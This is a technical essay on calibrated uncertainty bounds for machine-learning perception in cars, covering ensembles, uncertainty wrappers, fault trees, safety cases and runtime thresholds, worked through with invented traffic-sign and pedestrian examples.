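The wrapper's developers have criticised Bayesian networks and deep ensembles because their predictions have no statistical guarantees. Gerber and colleagues write that this makes them generally not dependable, and Jöckel and colleagues made the same point in 2023. The criticism is true of the raw outputs. Even if five networks all give "50" a probability of 99%, such outputs may be wrong more than 1% of the time.

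Temperature scaling can bring an ensemble's average confidence in line with its accuracy on held-out data. But *JUCAL* points out that this method raises or lowers all uncertainty together, because it uses a single constant. An ensemble can be too cautious on familiar images and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, in which case correcting one problem makes the other worse.

The method in *JUCAL* uses two constants. It divides all raw scores by c₁, as temperature scaling does, and multiplies each member's distance from the average score by c₂. With the raw scores fₘ of member m and their average f̄, the new prediction is

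p = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ )

In an invented example, two members choose between the signs "50" and "80", and each member's score is its raw score for "50" minus its raw score for "80". Scores of 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 73% and 95% for "50", or 84% on average. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2, the scores move apart to 0 and 4, and the average falls to 74%. If both members have a score of 2, the average stays at 88%. The second constant therefore lowers confidence mainly where members disagree.

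On text classification tasks, this made prediction sets up to 20% smaller than existing calibration methods did. An ensemble of five networks with two constants could outperform an ensemble of 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. The estimate is better, but it is still not an upper bound with a confidence level.

Developers can get such a bound for an ensemble as they can for SPROUT, by counting errors on fresh, representative cases. They can first group the ensemble's outputs by average score or by disagreement. The important difference is therefore whether a method is calibrated, not whether it is a wrapper or an ensemble.

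### Disagreement as a quality factor

Like SPROUT's measures, the ensemble's disagreement can serve as a quality factor in a wrapper's tree. The wrapped model is then the whole ensemble, and its output is the answer with the highest average score.

To see what this could add, take the invented test set of 9,000 clear and 1,000 rainy images, now used for calibration, and suppose that the ensemble makes the same 100 errors as the single model did. The tree splits by weather and then by whether all members give the same answer:

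| Group | Images | Errors | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, all | 9,000 | 20 | 0.42% |
| Clear, members agree | 8,900 | 8 | 0.24% |
| Clear, members disagree | 100 | 12 | 25% |
| Rain, all | 1,000 | 80 | 11% |
| Rain, members agree | 800 | 16 | 4.0% |
| Rain, members disagree | 200 | 64 | 43% |

Agreement among the ensemble's members lowers the bound in both kinds of weather, and disagreement marks a small group of outputs that the car should hardly use. The weather is still useful, because without it the tree would put all 9,700 images on which the members agree into one leaf, with 24 errors and a bound of 0.45%. That bound is correct on average, but in rain the ensemble is wrong in 2% of the cases where its members agree.

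Real ensembles may not separate the errors this well. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well 18 methods distinguish right from wrong answers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network, and most of the newer methods did no better than deep ensembles and dropout. Two methods that train a network to output a distribution over probabilities did considerably better.

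For a wrapper, this suggests trying the softmax score as a quality factor first. It needs no extra computation, and calibration makes its overconfidence harmless because the tree uses the score only to sort cases. Developers can then check whether disagreement among additional networks lowers the bounds further.

### Do the two parts measure different things?

An ensemble's other advantage is that it can indicate where more training data would help. This depends on mutual information measuring a lack of knowledge, which Wimmer and colleagues dispute. Their example is a model with no information about whether an answer is "yes" or "no", which therefore assigns equal plausibility to every probability between 0% and 100%. The formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect all of the uncertainty to be epistemic.

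Mutual information reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when half the weight is on 0% and half on 100%, as in case B. This weighting reflects more knowledge, because it rules out all the values in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

They also object that the mutual information changes when all predictions shift by the same amount. If half the members predict 40% and half predict 60%, it is 0.03 bits. For 80% and 100% it is 0.11 bits, although the gap is again 20 percentage points. This objection is weaker than the first, because a member that predicts 100% assigns zero probability to an answer to which the others assign 20%, which is arguably a more serious disagreement.

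Another problem is that the aleatoric estimate comes from the same incomplete knowledge as the epistemic estimate. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The noise in the images was the same throughout, so the aleatoric estimate should have approached its final value from below. In three of four cases, however, it started high and fell as the training set grew. When they reduced the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low, even though accuracy collapsed.

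The choice of method also affects how uncertainty is divided into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Networks trained to tell upright from flat rectangles were given irregular polygons, which belonged to neither class. Almost all of the added uncertainty was epistemic with a Laplace approximation, while both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose with a deep ensemble. A developer using these numbers to decide whether to collect more data could therefore reach different conclusions from the same images.

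Mucsányi and colleagues looked for the same problem on a larger scale. If the two parts measured different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods to which the split applies, where 1 means that both parts rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

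Young shows that an ensemble can miss almost all epistemic uncertainty. In a noisier version of the dry-and-rainy construction, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits. The ensemble's eight members trained on many versions of the problem in which the hidden fact varied at random. The best single prediction was therefore 50/50, and all eight learned to give it. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, so nearly all of the uncertainty looked aleatoric.

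A traffic-sign ensemble usually learns from one fixed dataset instead. Young analyses this case for a simple linear model with more parameters than examples. The variance between members grows with the square of the scale of their random starting weights, even when the data stay the same. Real networks lie between these two cases, and neither result gives the size of the error for a particular camera model.

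Young adds that recalibration cannot reveal the mistake. A model that gives two answers a 50% probability each, where each is right half the time, passes every calibration test. A wrapper's bound for such cases would still be correct, but the mistake matters to a developer who has to decide which images to collect next.

### Replies and remaining uses

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many purposes. They start from a decision and the loss that a wrong decision causes, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the model's predictions. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall after further data, which depends on how developers gather the data. They regard the two components of the entropy split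 as only estimates of such quantities, which can be very inaccurate when there is little data.

They also separate a model's uncertainty from its performance. Uncertainty comes from the model alone, while measuring performance requires comparison with correct answers or some other reference. This distinction supports the case for calibrating wrappers, although the paper is not about them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) accepts much of the criticism but argues that one formula can include both. The formula combines terms for the model's own uncertainty with a bias term for the comparison with an external reference.

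Others keep the split but replace entropy with variance. For an answer to which member m gives probability pₘ, the formula is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this version on the grounds that it avoids the objections of Wimmer and colleagues. It does remove the effect of shifting all predictions, since the epistemic part is 0.01 both for 40% and 60% and for 80% and 100%. But the objection about ignorance remains, because the epistemic part is only 0.083 when all probabilities are equally plausible, a third of the 0.25 in case B.

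*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues for using mutual information when predictions are numerical. Two ensemble members can predict the same average distance to a pedestrian even though one gives a single likely distance and the other gives two. Mutual information reflects this difference, which the variance of their averages misses. This advantage disappears when the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", because one probability then describes the whole prediction.

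The high correlations may also depend partly on how the networks are trained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a correlation between the two parts of 0.985 for a model built on a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, so their figures may overstate the problem for other models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also describes another benchmark, in which deep ensembles with the entropy split separated the two parts best, but no method separated them fully.

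Despite this, researchers still use the split. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard for rejecting doubtful outputs, detecting unfamiliar inputs and active learning, in which a program chooses which images people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing images by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information tracks what a model learns from the next few examples, which is what matters when people label images in small batches.

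Developers of a wrapper could use an ensemble this way to choose training images, but they would have to keep the calibration data separate. In the invented example, the members disagree on 100 of the 9,000 clear images, and those 100 contain 12 of the 20 errors. If developers moved them from the calibration set to the training set, the observed error rate in clear weather would drop from 0.22% to 0.09% even if retraining corrected none of the errors. Cars would still meet such signs as often as before, so the new bound would be calculated from a sample that leaves out the hardest cases.

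## Can the bounds be used in hazard analysis?

Engineers can use wrapper bounds in hazard analysis, which connects errors to possible accidents, if they calibrate the bounds for the right failure modes and do not need extremely low probabilities. The failure mode matters because some wrong outputs are more dangerous than others. A car that reads a "50" sign as "30" drives too slowly for a while, but one that reads it as "80" may hit somebody. A wrapper calibrated on all misread signs does not distinguish between these errors.

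### Hazards, guidewords and fault trees

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car driving well above the speed limit. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the hazardous events that a system could cause and judge the risk of each. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, they rate severity, exposure and controllability (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Severity is how bad the injuries could be, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the event matters, and controllability is whether people could still prevent harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and a higher level requires more rigorous development.

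Engineers then have to connect each hazard with individual components. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "no", "late" or "other than" to a component's output and ask what each deviation would cause. A fault tree starts from the hazardous event and branches down to its possible causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them must occur together. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) mentions earlier work that combines the two techniques to derive safety requirements.

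### A separate wrapper for each failure mode

For a system that finds and reads traffic signs, the guidewords lead to at least five failure modes:

| Guideword | Failure mode | Possible consequence | Outputs the wrapper has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no report although there is a sign | car keeps an outdated limit | "no sign" |
| other than | "80" reported for a "50" sign | car drives too fast | reported signs |
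| as well as | report of a sign that does not exist | car brakes suddenly | reported signs |
| elsewhere | sign for the exit lane placed over the car's own lane | car brakes suddenly | reported positions |
| late | correct report after the car has passed the sign | car is too fast for a while | series of images of one sign |

Each row needs its own error counts and therefore its own wrapper, or at least its own set of bounds. The traffic-sign wrapper of Groß and colleagues covers only the "other than" row. Their images all show a sign, so the calibration data contain no cases of the system overlooking one.

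Hawkins (2025) makes similar distinctions in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, an example written for the British standards body BSI. The system must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A false report matters because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

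The wrapper's bound and the miss rate that engineers usually measure have different denominators. In the invented example of 100,000 signs, 1,000 were stop signs and the component missed 50 of them. That is 5% of the stop signs, but only 0.05% of the 98,951 "not a stop sign" outputs. Multiplying each rate by its own denominator gives the same 50 misses. Engineers who multiplied the wrapper's 0.05% by the number of stop signs would expect one miss in 2,000 stop signs, a hundred times too few.

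A bound for a broad failure mode also covers any narrower one within it. If at most 1.6% of outputs are wrong, at most 1.6% are wrong in the dangerous direction. Counting only the dangerous errors usually gives a lower bound. Suppose a leaf has 1,000 calibration cases with five errors, and in one of those errors the model reported too high a limit. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is 1.6% for any misreading but 0.92% for a limit that is too high.

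### A fault tree for a misread speed limit

Let the hazardous event be that the car adopts a speed limit that is too high. Suppose it passes 60 speed-limit signs an hour, each in conditions where the wrapper's bound is 0.72%, the lowest in the study by Groß and colleagues. The expected number of misreadings is then at most

60 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.43 per hour

or about one every 2.3 hours. That is a favourable assumption, because only about two thirds of the cases in the study fell into this leaf. If the car used no other leaf, it would make at most 0.28 misreadings an hour but would have no usable reading for a third of the signs.

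Most misreadings may not be hazardous. As an invented continuation, suppose engineers find that a quarter of them give a limit that is too high, and that the car compares every reading with a digital map and adopts the lower limit. The map is wrong in 5% of places. A simple fault tree would multiply these figures:

| Step | Calculation | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sign misread | 60 × 0.72% | 0.43 |
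| Reported limit too high | × 25% | 0.11 |
| Map does not correct it | × 5% | 0.0054 |

The result is about one event in 185 hours. The 25% needs its own bound because it is also estimated from a limited number of errors. The direct count described above avoids this step.

A missed sign at the start of a lower speed limit would also cause the hazard, so it belongs under an OR gate with the misread sign. Engineers can add the two frequencies. The sum is never too low, even if the causes are related, because it counts an event twice if both causes occur together.

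### Why bounds cannot simply be multiplied at an AND gate

The last step of the calculation is an AND gate, because the misread sign and the wrong map have to coincide. The correct formula for two events A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B in the cases where A has occurred. The fault tree used the map's average error rate of 5%, which is correct only if misread signs and map errors are independent.

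Camera and map errors often share causes. Temporary signs at roadworks, for example, may be dirty, crooked and missing from the map. If the map is wrong in 40% of the places where the camera reports too high a limit, the event occurs about once in 23 hours instead of once in 185. The product of the two inputs can therefore be eight times too low even when both are correct upper bounds. Without information about the dependence, the only safe bound for an AND gate is the smaller of its two inputs, so the analysis could give the map no credit beyond its own error rate.

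Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, show how much the assumption of independence is worth. Their paper describes the method that BMW used to develop and gain approval for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The researchers estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and for independent sensors the whole arrangement then fails with probability

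p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. These are average estimates. If the inputs are instead Clopper-Pearson bounds at 99.9% confidence, the result is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the average estimate.

Werling and colleagues justify assuming independence by the sensors' different technologies (camera, laser scanner and radar), and call this a first analysis. But if spray blinds both the camera and the laser scanner in one encounter in 10,000, the system fails at least nine times as often as calculated, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. If engineers assume nothing about dependence, they can conclude from the three estimates only that the system misses at most 0.3% of pedestrians, because the sensors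 together make about six misses per 1,000 encounters and each system failure requires at least two.

Engineers can avoid the assumption by counting joint failures on calibration data, as Groß and colleagues did for successive images of a sign. For the map example, engineers would count how often the camera and the map are wrong at the same place and calculate one bound from that count. The bound then holds without the assumption, but most of the hundredfold saving in data is lost.

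### From a bound and a confidence level to one probability

*Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) says that conventional fault tree analysis takes one failure probability for each cause and treats it as either exact or a point estimate. A wrapper gives a bound on the error probability and a confidence level, such as 0.69% and 99.9%. An analyst who enters only the 0.69% ignores the possibility that the calibration sample was misleading.

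To include it, let u be the true error probability of a leaf and U its bound, which varies from one calibration sample to another. If the bound holds, u is at most U. If the bound is too low, u is still at most 1, like any probability. Both cases fit into one line:

u ≤ U + 1[U < u]

The last term equals 1 when the bound is too low and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all possible calibration samples gives

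u ≤ E[U] + P(U < u) ≤ E[U] + (1 − CL)

At 99.9% confidence, the second term adds at most 0.1 percentage points, which raises an average bound of 0.69% to 0.79%. That increase is tolerable here, but it is a thousand times a target of one in a million, and more data at the same confidence level would not reduce it. At 99.99999% confidence, the term falls to one in ten million, but a leaf would need about 18 million error-free cases to keep the sum of the two terms below one in a million.

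The added term is very pessimistic because it treats every output as wrong whenever the bound is too low. The bound cannot fall short by more than u, so for a leaf that engineers select before calibration, the term shrinks to u(1 − CL). If u is 0.7%, the term is 0.0007 percentage points instead of 0.1. With this refinement, the confidence level adds little, and the number of calibration cases becomes the main obstacle to low targets.

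### How many cases a safety target requires

For a leaf without errors, the number of independent cases needed at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9 divided by the target:

| Target per sign | Misreadings per hour at 60 signs | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | 0.43 | 956 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.001 | 414,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00006 | 6.9 million |

At 60 signs an hour, collecting 6.9 million signs would take 115,000 hours of driving, all in the conditions of a single leaf. One error would raise the requirement to 9.2 million signs. Adding artificial rain to existing photographs would not help much, because 28 versions of one sign are not independent samples.

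Whether such numbers are necessary depends on what else protects people. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works from the hazard down to the model for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots also watch for these signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. An earlier fault tree had allotted a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight to the model missing a sign. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign because an average flight passes two such signs.

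Showing with 99.9% confidence that a target of 2 errors in 10,000 signs is met would require about 34,500 error-free signs, a large number to collect at airports but not an impossible one. The system has 12 images in which to confirm each sign, so Pai can derive a less demanding requirement for a single image, although this again depends on how errors in successive images are related.

Hawkins makes a similar calculation for roads. A hazard analysis sets the number of missed stop signs allowed per 1,000 miles, and engineers divide that number by the number of stop signs expected over that distance. With one allowed miss and 500 expected signs, the target would be 0.2% per sign. A wrapper could support that figure with about 3,500 error-free cases in the relevant leaf.

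### Feeding hazard conditions into a Bayesian network

Hazard analysis can also identify the conditions under which a model is likely to fail. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a car that parks itself. They use a fault tree to trace the causes of one hazard, hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and list measurable conditions for each cause. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, light, the sun's angle, the car's speed and the curvature of the road, while braking also depends on the road surface.

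They then divide most conditions into ranges. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst of five fog classes covers visibility below 60 metres. A wrapper developer could use these conditions as candidate quality factors, and the fault tree would document why each factor was included.

They build a Bayesian network from the fault tree. This is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow represents a dependence. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that influence it. During operation, the car feeds the observed weather, road type and speed into the network, which calculates a confidence score. Other parts of the network represent how completely the training data cover the relevant scenes, how much the model's predictions vary under Monte Carlo dropout, and how well developers tested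 the model.

A network of this kind can represent a shared cause, which a simple AND gate cannot. In an invented example, it is foggy 5% of the time:

| | Fog | No fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a pedestrian | 20% | 0.2% | 1.19% |
| Laser scanner misses a pedestrian | 10% | 0.1% | 0.595% |
| Both miss, if independent within each column | 2% | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the two sensors' average error probabilities would give 0.007%, which is fourteen times too low. Multiplying the probabilities separately for fog and clear air, then averaging the results, accounts for the fog. Leaf bounds allow the same calculation if engineers sort both sensors' cases by the same conditions. Shared causes that nobody recorded, such as dark clothing, would still make the result too low.

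The numbers in the tables are the weak point. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have experts set the initial values, which developers can later refine with operational or simulation data. At AND gates, they multiply the input probabilities. They measure data coverage as the share of samples that show relevant scenes, so a data set with 30% relevant images scores 0.3 whether the model fails on 1% or 50% of them.

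The network was demonstrated in the CARLA simulator with changing weather, but its scores were not compared with the detector's errors. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the detector is right in 90% of such situations, whereas a leaf bound is calculated directly from counted errors. Developers could combine the two approaches by replacing the expert values for the detector with leaf bounds.

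The researchers also used a decision tree to learn limits of safe operation from simulation runs, and one of its rules needs checking. At high speed and in heavy rain, the tree accepts fog values up to about 2,615 and rejects higher ones. If these values are metres of visibility, as in the researchers' own list of conditions, the rule allows driving in poor visibility but not in better visibility. An expert reviewing the tree could notice such a rule.

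### A failure estimate for each operating situation

CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that divides driving into a fixed grid of situations, takes its numbers from observed successes and failures. It gives each component a "safety contract" containing assumptions about how often each situation occurs and a guarantee for each situation, such as the probability of detecting a pedestrian. It also combines the guarantees into one overall figure, weighted by how common the situations are.

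For r detections, s misses, a prior weight W and a prior probability a, the estimated detection probability is

E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, this adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The next table converts the published results for people in street scenes into miss probabilities and adds the Clopper-Pearson bounds that a wrapper would state for the same counts:

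| Situation | People | Missed | CUBICS estimate of miss probability | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 8,549 | 34.7% | 36% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35.0% | 37% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 41.9% | 50% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 75.0% | 96% |

The overall rate does not show the poor performance in fog. CUBICS gives an average estimate and reports separately how much of it rests on the prior, while the wrapper accounts for the lack of data in the bound. The difference is largest where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues had data on only one truck in fog at night. The detector missed it, and CUBICS estimates a miss probability of 67%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 100%. In practice, a wrapper would merge such a small group with a neighbouring leaf, and the miss would be averaged with other cases.

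An average estimate is convenient for a fault tree because it is a single number, but it can be too low about as often as too high. It also depends on the prior. Changing the prior probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimated detection rate in fog from 22% to 28%, but changes the estimate in clear daylight by only 0.04 percentage points.

Both methods assume that cases within a group fail independently and at a constant rate. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster, for example around people in dark clothing at night, and that old observations keep their full weight even if the model's performance has since changed. They add that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one, although each counts as one failure. In a hazard analysis, engineers could address this by defining the failure mode more narrowly, as with the speed limits.

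### How the bounds enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites the standard UL 4600, under which such an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. Developers who present a wrapper's bound as evidence therefore also have to show that the calibration data were representative, independent and correctly labelled.

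*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine such evidence into one number. In its invented example, a car must stop at stop signs. A safety violation occurs if the model overlooks a sign and the system gives no warning that its output may be wrong. The target is a violation probability of at most 0.2%, at 99.99% confidence.

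If tests were the only evidence, the model would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images of stop signs. Kläs and colleagues then add what happens on the road. Let t be the upper bound on the miss rate from tests, o the probability of being outside the scope, d the share of misses that the system flags as doubtful, and g the share of out-of-scope cases it detects. The probability of a violation is at most

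t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

In the example, o is assumed to be 0.05%. An uncertainty wrapper can provide d by flagging outputs with a high bound. The system flags 85 of about 200 misses, so with 99.99% confidence it flags at least 30% of all misses. Half of the out-of-scope cases occur abroad, and GPS detects 99% of these, so g is 49.5%.

Wrong labels also matter. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the worst case is that each of them hides a miss, so engineers have to subtract 0.1 percentage points from the permitted test result:

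| Evidence included, step by step | Highest permitted t, perfect labels | Highest permitted t, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Possible use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Flagging of doubtful outputs | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With tests only, one wrong label in a thousand lowers the limit on misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. This loss is larger than the gain from the wrapper's flagging, so checking labels may be the better investment for a team with a limited budget.

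The test bound and the flagging rate each hold with 99.99% confidence, so the combination holds with at least 99.98% confidence, not the 99.99% the paper states. The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of flagging, because it counts flags in cases outside the scope. With these numbers, the effect is less than one in a million.

Kläs and colleagues do not credit statistical scope detectors such as SafeML with any reduction, because nobody can measure what share of out-of-scope cases these detectors would find, but they still recommend them as a last line of defence. They also let o grow with time, since sign designs and streets change. The safety case is therefore valid only for a limited time, because once o reaches 0.2% without any detection, no test result can meet the target.

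In this argument, the wrapper serves as an alarm, and the individual bounds are not needed. Flagging every output would make d 100%, so engineers also have to state in the safety case how often the system raises a flag and how the car responds. They could instead use the bounds and let the car act on "no stop sign" only in leaves where the bound is low enough. The target then has to be set for "no stop sign" outputs, because the bounds apply to those outputs.

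### What the standards say about probabilities

None of the three main automotive standards gives engineers a procedure for turning a tolerable accident risk into an error probability for a camera model.

| Standard | Subject | Treatment of error probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | no explicit estimate for software |
| ISO 21448 | hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms | suggests breaking down a vehicle-level criterion for highly automated cars but stays vague about how |
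| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety of AI in road vehicles | presupposes targets from the vehicle level |

The first entry follows *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020). ISO 26262 assumes that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software errors to an acceptable level. Werling and colleagues make the criticisms in the other two rows. They add that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, which does not suit a perception system that will always make a few errors.

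*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other standards. Its introduction states that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document includes a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments and helps developers build an argument for their own project. A wrapper's bound could be evidence in such an argument, but complying with the document does not by itself establish that 0.72% is low enough. ISO already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision.

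### The case for and against numerical targets

The traditional objection is that software does not fail at random. A worn brake may fail today or next year, but a program with a bug gives the same wrong result each time it receives the same input. Kläs and colleagues say this is why existing safety standards set no target probabilities for software. Pai reports that aviation guidelines also intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a rigorous development process instead.

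A trained model is also deterministic, but the road supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order. Pai defines its failure probability as the total probability of all inputs that it gets wrong:

P(wrong) = Σₓ P(x) × 1[the output for x is wrong]

A wrapper bounds this same error probability within one leaf. The probability depends on both the model and the road. Conventional software has an error probability too, but its developers can hope to remove most bugs. Kläs and colleagues consider errors likely to remain in a trained model, and they point out that methods exist to estimate how often those errors will occur.

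*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests that if software standards covered the errors of trained models, the acceptable error rate should be part of the system's specification, as it is for hardware. Kaindl and Kramer expect a model's error rate to depend on the driving situation, much as the failure probability of hardware can depend on temperature. They proposed theoretical bounds calculated largely from the training data, but these were orders of magnitude away from the measured error rates. Counting errors on calibration data gives much tighter bounds but requires additional labelled cases.

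Numerical targets also help developers see trade-offs. Without them, a developer could not tell that label errors matter more than the wrapper's flags in the stop-sign example. The main alternative to setting targets for components is to test the complete car, which according to Werling and colleagues would take a large fleet and many years.

But a precise number can be based on weak inputs. The scope estimate is an expert's judgement, the independence assumed at an AND gate may not hold, and a target of one in a million requires more data than most projects will ever have. Herd and colleagues consider complete statistical evidence for a whole driving system infeasible, and note that industry combines numbers for selected components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

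How low the bounds must be depends largely on whether a driver can correct the system's errors. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limit on the steering force prevents the manoeuvres that a driver could not correct. For failures that the driver can correct, a rate of one in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate it. Similarly, the bounds that wrappers have achieved could contribute to the safety argument for a speed-limit display with an attentive driver. If nobody is watching the road, the perception system has to meet much stricter targets, and the published bounds are far too high for it to do so alone.

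A target can also be too easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues mention a warning function for a risk that people have so far accepted without any warning. Even a warning that often fails would be an improvement, so its numerical target could be lax. They therefore add a second argument to the numerical one, in which developers must show that they reduced errors as far as reasonably practicable. A team whose wrapper gives a bound of 0.72% against a target of 1% would still have to fix a cause of misread signs that it could easily avoid.

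## What can a system do with the bound while it is running?

Engineers can specify a car's response to a doubtful output in the safety case, but the car often has only a fraction of a second to carry it out. It can reject the output, switch to a simpler function, slow down, keep a larger distance or ask a person. All of these have drawbacks, and some are unsafe in some situations.

### Responses to a high bound

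Rejecting an output is the easiest response to build. If the camera model outputs "speed limit 80" with a bound of 25%, the control software can ignore the reading and wait for the next image. This is safe only if the car behaves safely in the meantime, which it may not if it ignores a new, lower limit and keeps driving at the old one.

In the simplex pattern, engineers pair a capable but complex function with a simple one that they have verified thoroughly, and add a switch between them. The car normally uses the complex function but can switch to the simple one when the wrapper's bound is high. For speed limits, the simple function might keep to the lower of the map's limit and the last reliable reading. The switch has to act early enough, because even a fully verified emergency brake can't prevent a collision once the car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

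A safety component that outputs only yes or no also makes the car change its behaviour abruptly. Trapp (2025) proposes one that outputs an "alertness" value between 0 and 1, so that the normal driving function can adapt, for instance by slowing a little, before the safety component has to intervene.

Slowing down reduces the harm from an error and gives the camera time for more images. Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues, in *Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, calculate how much a car has to slow down when it is unsure how slippery the road is. They require that the car can stop within a set distance at a chosen level of risk. In a simplified version that ignores reaction time, let the friction coefficient be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The highest permitted speed for a stopping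 distance d is then

v = √(2 g d (m − z s))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and z is 3.09 for a risk of 0.1%. With 50 metres to stop and an average friction of 0.6, the car may drive at 75 km/h if s is 0.05, but only at 42 km/h if s is 0.15. The expected friction is the same in both cases.

Asking a person takes the longest. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 140 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and understand the problem. Laboratory staff have more time and can examine a doubtful blood sample by hand.

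### Choosing a threshold

For most of these responses, engineers have to decide how high a bound the car will accept. As an invented example, suppose a wrapper sorts 10,000 speed-limit readings into four leaves:

| Conditions | Readings | Upper bound | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6,000 | 0.5% | 24 |
| Light rain | 2,500 | 2% | 40 |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 6% | 50 |
| Heavy rain | 500 | 25% | 100 |

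The car uses a reading only if its bound is at or below the threshold:

| Threshold | Readings accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate of accepted readings | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 214 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 114 | 1.2% | 400 |
| 3% | 8,500 | 64 | 0.75% | 1,350 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 24 | 0.40% | 3,810 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | – | 9,786 |

As the threshold gets stricter, the system rejects more correct readings for each error it avoids. It rejects four per error avoided when the threshold drops from 30% to 10%, 19 from 10% to 3%, and about 62 from 3% to 1%. At 0.1% the function is never available, because no leaf has a bound that low.

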